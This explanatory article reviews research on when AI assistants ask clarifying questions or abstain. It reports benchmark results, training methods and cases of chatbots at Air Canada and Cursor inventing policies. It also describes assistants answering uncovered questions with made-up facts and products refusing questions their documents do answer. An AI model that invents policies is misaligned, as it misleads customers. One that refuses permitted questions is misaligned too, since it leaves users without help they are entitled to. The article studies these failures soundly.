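| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

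When the instructions didn't mention asking for clarification, the models almost never asked, much as in Su and Cardie's answering test. When told it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did so when it should. But stronger encouragement does not reliably help. It made Llama question nearly every user and DeepSeek ask less often, and it had no effect on Qwen. The vague summaries left out more than real users usually do, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to notice.

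Models released later also differed widely in how often they asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recorded 300 sessions on seven workplace tasks in which agents could ask the user a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often but performed worse than Claude, which never asked more than one question in a session. Other differences between the models could explain that result.

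### Models of 2026

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in which the agent can find the gaps only after it has started working. They took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could already solve, then removed a few important details from each, made them ambiguous or contradicted them. In one database task, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop has to be. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only if the question was about that detail and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

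Many of the gaps became visible only when the agent looked at the database. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues measured the quality of asking by *recall* (R), the share of gaps the agent resolved, and *precision* (P), the share of its questions that were about a real gap. They combined them into one score:

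Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%. The score penalises needless questions, as *c* does in the rule for when to ask, but it gives them the same weight in every task. For a bank transfer, recall should probably count for more.

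The effect on task completion was large. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, had to ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

These drops make the models' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent has an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps. It has a 13% chance of noticing all four in one attempt, and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. Missed details matter in real work too, but a client can usually have one wrong detail in a program corrected.

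Scores rose quickly during the year. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for the older Opus 4.6 and 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The scores are unlabelled but are probably the share of tasks solved within three attempts. Opus 4.6's score is well above the 24% that the paper's results imply, so the test may have changed, and the scores are best compared only with each other. Better programming cannot account for much of the improvement, because GPT-5.4 could already solve most of the tasks when it had all the details. The newer models must be better at finding the gaps, asking about them and using the answers.

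But the leaderboard measures asking under favourable conditions, since every agent is told that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when it can't find the answer itself. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding products in their default state on the same kind of task. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 3% of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7%. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but the agents rarely used it, and in some products the surrounding software discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had begun writing code.

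The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and rewrote the instructions. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded to being told that it must ask or fail, and its average rose from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring the missing detail from existing code. A low rate of asking can therefore come from the product's instructions as well as from the model, and Su and Cardie's answering test could not separate the two causes. The newest models may have better defaults, but a high leaderboard score doesn't establish that.

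### How often Claude Code asks in everyday use

Tests like these use gaps that researchers created, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of real work with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often on them. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. It adds that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it acts, could affect the result.

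Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

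Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about a vague request. Offering a choice between approaches can also clarify what the user wants, so the total share of clarifying questions is probably higher. Anthropic did not count the vague requests that Claude Code acted on without asking, so neither share measures how often Claude Code asks when a request is vague. The low scores in *HiL-Dynamics* are compatible with the frequent questions in Anthropic's data, because an agent can ask many useful questions about how to proceed and still overlook the details it needs most.

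### What users lose when the model does not ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared agents that could not ask questions with agents instructed that they must, giving both the vague summaries. Asking raised the number of problems solved by up to 74%. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full reports, but Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own. Llama asked few questions, and they tended to be general, such as whether the user knew of a workaround.

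Asking more questions did not always yield more information. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked the user about six questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four and learned about as much. Claude usually explored the code first and asked only for what it could not find. The simulated user was more cooperative than many real users, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller in practice.

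Guessing can also succeed. One of the vague summaries concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask which rule the user wanted. It assumed from its knowledge of internet standards that the existing cutoff was wrong, and it produced a working solution. Its guess was good because the missing detail followed a public convention. A private preference, such as how a company rounds its invoices, would have been much harder to guess.

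*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models and to tasks closer to paid work. It used 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The agent could ask a simulated client an unlimited number of questions, but then had to write the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks. For two cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured results without the client and with the complete requirements.

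| Model | No client | After asking the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For Luna, asking questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements. The figure for GLM was 52%. The rest of the gap comes from requirements that the agents did not ask about or did not understand. Across the nine models, agents still misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

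The scores of 5% and 6% probably overstate the harm of not asking. The automatic tests required the software to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, and the agents had to get some of those details from the client. A program that does the right job but uses another format fails, though a human client might accept it after a small change. The agents were also told to clarify such details, so the experiment measures the value of asking, not whether they would have asked unprompted.

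Programming agents can be told to ask before they start, but in an ordinary conversation the details often come out gradually, and the model may commit to an answer too early. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. If the melting comes last, a model that answers too soon will give three hours instead of the correct five.

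Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which 15 models received instructions in pieces over several messages. The conversations covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting the same pieces in a single message gave 95% of the original performance, so splitting the text does not explain most of the drop. The models mainly became less consistent rather than less able. Their results in the best conversations fell by 16%, while the difference between their good and bad conversations more than doubled.

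One of the main causes of the drop in performance was that the models answered too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the missing facts. This happened even though the scoring favoured early guesses, since a conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was correct. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

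The experiment did not compare models that asked with models that answered, so the 39% drop cannot be attributed solely to failing to ask. A model could also have avoided much of the drop by waiting, or by discarding its first solution when new facts arrived. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well out of date, and newer ones may recover better. Laban and Hayashi believe real conversations would go worse than their simulations, in which the user always supplied everything the model needed. On the other hand, real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per message.

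*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) notes that developers tend to send coding agents short, incomplete instructions and correct the result when they review it. This saves them from thinking of every detail beforehand, but it relies on the model to abandon its earlier assumptions. When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new one with all the information in the first message. In a test on four of the tasks, repeating everything at the end of the old conversation raised GPT-4o's average score from 59% to 77%, while giving it the full instruction at the start produced 93%.

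## How are models taught to ask better questions?

Developers usually finish training a language model with ratings of its replies. Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a question contains no answer and the rater never sees the better answer it would have led to.

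Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. They call this speculation, and they did not study the raters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, had offered another explanation, that the training data contains few conversations with clarifying questions. Both may be true, but developers would address the first by changing how they score replies and the second by adding more such conversations to the training data.

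The example of the imaginary shop shows how much the scoring matters. Five raters judge replies to "Can I return this after 30 days?" Three have a coat in mind and two have a laptop. Each rater gives 1 point for a correct answer about that product and 0 for anything else.

| Reply | Average score for this reply alone | Average score for the answer the customer ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, up to 60 days." | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
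| "Which product is it?" | 0/5 = 0 | 5/5 = 1 |

The question scores 0.6 lower than the guess when raters score the reply alone, but 0.4 higher when they score the outcome. If we subtract 0.2 for the customer's trouble, the question still scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. But if 19 out of 20 raters had a coat in mind, the guess would score 0.95, more than the question's 0.8, in line with the threshold for asking worked out earlier. Scoring the outcome therefore favors asking only when the benefit outweighs the customer's trouble.

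### Judging the answer that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi built a training method on this idea.

1. They take a question to which several annotators gave different answers, and treat each answer as the one a particular user expects.
2. The language model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Another model plays each user in turn and replies to each clarifying question. It can see the answer that user expects.
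4. An answering model reads the exchange and gives its answer.
5. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who received the answer they expected. The direct answer is a single guess for everyone, and its score is the share of users who expected it.
6. Training makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

When asking and answering directly score the same, the method favours the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. This works badly when the model lacks the fact. For the shop's exchange question, neither asking nor guessing leads to a correct answer, so both score 0 and the method favours an invented answer. The method does not score abstention, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

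They tested the method on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA with three small models. The table gives the F1 score, which here measures how well the answers users received match the answers they expected.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
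| The same, plus ratings of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply ratings came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. They clearly improved one model and made Llama 3 slightly worse, while rating the later answer added another 4 to 6 points in every case. This is decent evidence that single-reply ratings are poor at identifying useful questions, but weaker evidence that they caused models to stop asking in the first place.

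Oddly, the new method also helped more on clear questions, which have nothing to clarify. Compared with single-reply ratings, it added about 7 points on clear questions and between 2.5 and 5 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. The simulated user may instead be giving hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the expected answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. Real users can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

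Another version of the system could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking at random at the same rate scored 23.4. So the method taught models what to ask much better than it taught them when to ask.

### What a prompt can do

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still instruct it to ask clarifying questions. CLAM, an early example, used GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. It first shows the model a few questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, then measures the probability the model assigns to the label "ambiguous" for a new question. If the question seems clear, the model answers it. Otherwise, CLAM adds a line saying that the model has to ask a clarifying question, and the model continues the line by writing one. After the user replies, the model answers the original question using the whole exchange.

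To test this, Kuhn and colleagues took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous version of each. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A language model with the original question in its prompt played the user. A correct answer scored 1, or 0.8 if the system had asked a needless question first.

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.3 |
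| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 |
| Always asking | 48.3 |
| CLAM | 54.4 |

Without the penalty for needless questions, always asking would have scored 53.5 and CLAM 54.8, so most of CLAM's advantage came from asking fewer needless questions. The test was also easy, since a "she" that refers to nobody clearly shows that something is missing. Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA because its ambiguities are subtler. Su and Cardie later found that models did little better than guessing when they labeled AmbigQA questions, which suggests that CLAM would have struggled there.

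Newer prompts have also led models to ask needless questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions and had people write documents with its help. One participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Going by the reported times, people took about 6% longer with this prompt than without it.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

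CollabLLM's main contribution is a training method that looks several messages ahead. For each possible reply, a model playing the user continues the conversation, and the reply earns the average reward of the conversations that follow from it. The reward for one conversation is

R = S − min(λN, 1) + J

*S* measures how good the final result is, for example whether a program passes its tests. *N* is the length of the conversation in tokens, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized, up to a maximum penalty of 1. *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

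In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a finished program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not request. The other asks how the user wants the text split. A judge of helpfulness preferred the finished program. A score for immediate success gave both replies 0, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored clearly higher when two or three further exchanges were included, because it led to a program that passed every test. This is a single case, but the ranking reverses as it did in the shop calculation.

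Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on document writing, programming and mathematics. In one trained version, 13% of programs passed their tests and 16.5% of mathematics answers were correct, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions. These are large relative gains from a very low base. The paper also reports a 46% improvement in "interactivity", but this deserves less weight because the training reward included a model's score for much the same quality.

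A study with 201 human participants is more persuasive. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and they finished 10.4% sooner. So questions can save time overall, at least in writing tasks where the user starts with only a rough idea. However, some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already provided.

A reward for the final result doesn't show the model which of its questions helped. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward the questions themselves in *When and What to Ask*. For their test, AskBench, a language model alters exam questions in two ways. In one setting it removes details, so that a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. In the other it adds a false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. Every altered question has a checklist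 of details to obtain or claims to correct.

During training, a judge model compares each message with the checklist.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of the checklist | 1 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | 1 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1 |
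| Last turn: is still asking | −2 |

A model earns 2 points if it asks about everything and then answers correctly, but loses 2 if it guesses immediately, even if the guess is right. This reward makes sense when every missing detail matters, but it also penalises sensible guesses. In the shop example, it would penalise the answer "yes, up to 60 days" even if 95% of customers meant a coat.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately for each setting and tested it on 400 conversations of each kind, drawn from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In the table, a needless question is one the model asks after it has dealt with the whole checklist.

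| Model | Missing details: correct | Missing details: all obtained | False claims: correct | False claims: all corrected | False claims: needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33% | 21% | 44% | 19% | 1% |
| Trained on missing details | 62% | 68% | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| Trained on false claims | 62% | 81% | 55% | 89% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 73% | 60% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 84% | 75% | 3% |

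Training clearly taught the small model to work through the checklist, but the gain in correct answers is harder to interpret. The version trained on missing details also improved from 65% to 94% on complete medical exam questions, so some of its gain on the altered questions must come from answering better rather than asking better. Gemini got 57% right while obtaining all the missing details in only 12% of cases, so many of the details were either unnecessary or easy to guess from the multiple-choice options.

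The model trained on false claims corrected more of them but gave fewer right answers than the version trained on missing details. It also asked a needless question in nearly half of the conversations. A false claim usually doesn't require a question, because the assistant can correct it and answer in the same message.

### Teaching a model when not to ask

Needless questions also increased when researchers tested the trained models on other tasks. Wu and colleagues gave the version of CollabLLM trained on programming a set of questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had learned something about ambiguity, not just to ask more often. But if only one in ten questions were ambiguous, more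 than four out of five of its requests for clarification would be needless.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback on IN3, a set of vague and clear requests to agents. The untrained model answered every clear request directly, but the trained versions did so for only 62.5% and 50%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just eight clear requests, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop was to be expected, because the training conversations started from questions with missing information and did little to encourage immediate answers.

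One remedy is to train on complete questions too. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes a premise from only about 30% of its training questions and leaves the rest answerable. Even so, it found that the training sometimes made ordinary reasoning somewhat worse.

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, instead try to measure which requests need a question. Five different language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups then shows how much the models disagree. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is

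−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The threshold is 0.45, so one dissenting model is enough to mark the request as unclear. Another model separately checks whether the request omits something important, and a further model resolves any conflict between the two signals. For each unclear request, CLAIM writes three possible questions with simulated replies, has the five models answer again, and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. This process can take 25 model calls, but the researchers use it only to prepare training examples. The finished system is a single model that immediately answers or asks a question.

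Disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether a question would help. Five models might well give five different return periods for the shop's mattresses, but the customer could not say which was right. Models can also agree on the most popular reading of a request that is ambiguous. In the training data, the two signals conflicted for 52% of the requests. A version trained on entropy alone was right about when to ask only 49% of the time on CLAMBER, a test in which half of the requests need clarification.

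The next table shows how often each approach correctly decided whether to ask. The figures for always asking follow from the share of requests in each test that need clarification.

| Approach | ClariLM test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 62% | 88% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 61% | 79% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on IN3's own examples | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| CLAIM | 82% | 87% | 65% |

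Training on IN3's own examples gave the best IN3 score in this table but hardly helped on CLAMBER. CLAIM did better across the three tests, and with about 10,000 training examples it roughly matched ClariLM, an earlier system that needed 120,000. But CLAIM's 87% on IN3 is no better than asking every time, so only the other two tests show that it can tell when to ask. Yang and colleagues also found that choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement raised the share that asked about the right thing from 43% to 55% on the ClariLM test. They did not test whether users got better final answers after replying.

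### Simulated users and real ones

All the training methods that judge a question by what follows it need someone to reply. Real people are too slow and expensive for the many conversations required, so researchers use language models to simulate users. Even in CLAM's simple test, the simulated user gave correct clarification in only 68% of the checked cases when two things shared a name, compared with 99% when a word was missing.

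Simulated users also make the assistant's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. A real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. An assistant trained with simulated customers like this gets little practice asking for missing details or handling vague replies.

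*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States and found that the simulated users overstated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones. Developers therefore cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained one small assistant with a language model told to act like a user, and another with a model that had learned from real users' messages to chatbots. The first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the simulated user it had trained with. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant to the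 untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the second to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also trained with a role-playing model but still pleased real people. How participants judged the assistants may explain part of the difference. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people chose between two replies at every turn. This has the same problem as rating single replies, because a useful question can lose to a finished draft. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant and rated the conversation and the finished document. The studies also used different models and rewards, so the conflict remains partly unexplained.

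A larger model trained on real messages produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. A shop with enough old chats could use them to build simulated customers. It would still need to test the resulting assistant with real customers, for which Zhou and colleagues recommend a small set of easy and hard tasks.

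## How often do systems answer questions their documents do not cover?

Some companies' assistants have made up a rule and presented it as policy when their documents didn't answer a customer's question. Two such cases became widely known.

### Two invented policies

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline later refused a refund because it did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it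 was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

In April 2025, users of the AI programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which explained the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and that the policy did not exist. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed the logouts on a bug in how the program managed logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Some users reportedly cancelled their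 subscriptions.

Neither case is good evidence about retrieval. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The airline's documents also covered his question, since the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The Cursor case is closer to the imaginary shop's mattress question, because no document could have contained a policy that didn't exist. But Goldman doesn't say whether the bot searched any documents before it replied.

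Invented answers are still a legal risk. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for those that sound like policy. But lawsuits and viral complaints can't be used to calculate how often assistants invent answers, because outsiders rarely know how many other questions the same assistant handled properly. To measure that rate, researchers need a large set of questions that they know the documents don't answer.

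### Removing the answer, then asking the question

*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes an easy way to produce questions that a system's documents do not cover, called a leave-one-out test.

1. The researchers turn the knowledge base into pairs of questions and answers. They take these from an existing list of frequently asked questions, or have a language model split the documents into single facts and write a question about each.
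2. A program discards pairs that are too similar to others, so that each remaining pair should cover something different.
3. The researchers remove one pair and put its question to the model, which can use only the other pairs.
4. A second model notes whether the first one abstained. If it answered, the second model compares the answer with the one the researchers removed.
5. The researchers restore the pair and repeat the process with the next one.

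In the shop, this would mean deleting the 60-day rule for clothing and then asking about the coat. The shop's staff know the right answer, so they can tell whether an ungrounded answer is also false. They couldn't check an answer to the mattress question this way until somebody decided the rule.

Foo and colleagues applied the test to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, using 331 questions about Singapore government policy. In the usual RAG setup, the model received the five remaining pairs closest to the question. The basic prompt instructed it to cite a fact from the context, or to say "no citation" if it found no relevant one. The strict prompt instructed it to rely only on the context, and to reply "I don't know" if it found no clear answer.

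With the strict prompt, the model abstained on 60.7% of the questions and answered the other 39.3%. Only 33.1% of those answers were even partly correct, so 66.9% were mostly wrong. The share of all questions that received a mostly wrong answer was therefore

0.393 × 0.669 ≈ 0.26

The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements. All figures are shares of the 331 questions, rounded to whole percentages.

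| Prompt | Material the model received | Abstained | At least partly correct | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 2% | 24% | 75% |
| Basic | All remaining pairs | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| Basic | Five closest pairs | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Strict | All remaining pairs | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| Strict | Five closest pairs | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The basic prompt did not forbid answers from parametric knowledge, so a model that answered and added "no citation" was following its instructions. The strict prompt did forbid them, which makes the remaining 39% of answers more worrying. With the five closest pairs, the strict prompt reduced mostly wrong answers from 139 to 87, but it also removed 16 answers that were at least partly correct. That trade-off is good for a government office or a shop, since these answers were acceptable only a third of the time, far below the 80% confidence that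 a penalty of *k* = 4 requires.

A third prompt presented the context as one person's opinions and asked what that person would say. Earlier research found that this makes models stick more closely to the text, but here the model abstained on only 38% of the questions, about as often as with the basic prompt.

The model also gave more wrong answers when it could read all the remaining pairs than when it received only five. Anthropic advises operators with a small knowledge base to put all of it into the prompt, and these results suggest that doing so can lead to more wrong answers to questions the knowledge base doesn't cover. They don't refute the advice, because Foo and colleagues asked only such questions, whereas the advice is meant to prevent the search from overlooking answers that are there.

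### How far to trust the 26%

Under the grading instructions, an answer was "mostly wrong", the lowest class, if it contained any factual error or left out something essential, such as a firm deadline or a condition of eligibility, so not every such answer contained an invented fact. The 26% is therefore an estimate of how often people would receive an answer they shouldn't act on, and the rate of invented facts was probably somewhat lower.

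The grader was a language model, GPT-4.1. It made only 4 mistakes in 338 replies when identifying abstentions. On the quality of the answers, it agreed with human graders in 86% of 206 cases, and its mistakes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The reported rates imply that people put 157 of the answers in the lowest class and GPT-4.1 put 153 there.

Foo and colleagues gave no margins of error. With 331 questions, chance alone could move the 26% by about 5 percentage points either way. The program that discarded similar pairs compared their words and meaning but did not check whether one pair implied the answer to another, so the remaining text may have supported some of the correct answers.

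The results also varied widely by subject. For each subject, the next table shows how well the model did without documents and how it behaved under the strict prompt when given the five closest pairs.

| Subject | Questions | Answers at least partly correct, without documents | Abstained, strict prompt | Mostly wrong, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving theory | 55 | 51% | 84% | 11% |
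| Health insurance | 29 | 22% | 69% | 17% |
| Immigration | 135 | 16% | 58% | 28% |
| Pensions | 112 | 21% | 51% | 34% |

The model abstained most on driving theory, which it knew best, and least on pensions, where about four in five of its answers from memory were mostly wrong. We might expect it to abstain more on subjects it knows less about. Foo and colleagues suggest that models are most uncertain about simple general knowledge and complex specialised knowledge. But half of this explanation rests on the health insurance results, which include only nine answers under the strict prompt, four of them acceptable.

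The documents themselves may explain more. The official list of pension questions contained many close variants of the same situation, and the researchers had to filter it more heavily than the other sources. The remaining pairs may still have closely resembled the missing one, as the shop's rules for coats and laptops resemble a rule for mattresses. The pension and immigration answers may also have contained more details to get wrong, because those questions came directly from official lists, while a language model wrote the others from single facts. The shop's return rules are similar to each other but have different numbers, which makes them closer to the pension questions than to the driving ones, so it would be unwise for the shop to expect the 11%.

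Mistakes like these are hard to catch afterwards. Foo and colleagues gave the answers to a Gemini model that could search the web but could not see the correct answers. It labelled 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual. When it labelled an answer false, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed too many false answers to protect users by itself. Checking was also easier here than it would be for a shop, because Singapore publishes these policies.

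### Three products on the market

Foo and colleagues chose the model, the search method and the prompts themselves, but many companies buy a finished product. In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested three such products, including one from their employer, CustomGPT.ai.

The test for missing answers came about by accident. The researchers had collected one web document for each of 1,000 short questions about public facts, then discovered that 18 of the documents did not contain the answers they were meant to provide. They kept those documents in the collection and asked every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product for the 18 questions with missing answers.

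| Product | Model | Answered | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22%) | 6 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98%) | 33 | 20 |

All 74 answers were ungrounded, but 45 were true. The products stated invented facts in 6%, 11% and 37% of trials, in the order the table lists them.

The sample is very small, at 18 questions. Each was asked three times, but the repeats add little information because the number of answered questions changed by at most one between rounds. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 3 and OpenAI's answered 4, which is too close for this test to rank them. With a sample of 18, the true rate for CustomGPT.ai could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%. Google's product differs from the other two by far more than chance could explain.

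The products also received different prompts. The researchers told the OpenAI and Google products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining. The CustomGPT.ai product does not accept an instruction with each request, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that it had never received theirs. They point out that this product still declined most often, so the mistake is unlikely to have favored their employer's product. That is fair, but a vendor can build caution into a product in other ways, so the figures describe three products rather than the models inside them. The Google product also ran a smaller Flash model because of a daily limit on the larger one, and all three ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each company has since released stronger models.

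The products may have differed because of what their searches returned. In the researchers' records, Google's search attached passages to practically every request, and the product almost always answered. CustomGPT.ai's search sometimes returned nothing, and the product then tended to decline. Declining is easier when the search returns nothing than when it returns a passage on the right subject with the wrong details, because the model then has to detect that the answer is missing.

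A system that declines whenever its search fails can also refuse questions that its documents answer. The CustomGPT.ai product abstained 289 times on such questions, about one in ten, and in 89% of these cases its search had returned no sources. The customer would have been told that the information was missing when only the search had failed. A product that declined every question would have had a perfect record on the 18 uncovered questions, so we can't judge a product by its rate of ungrounded answers without also knowing its rate of over-refusal.

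Do Rosario and colleagues combined the two using the scoring scheme from the rule for when to ask, with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, and averaged the result over all 1,000 questions.

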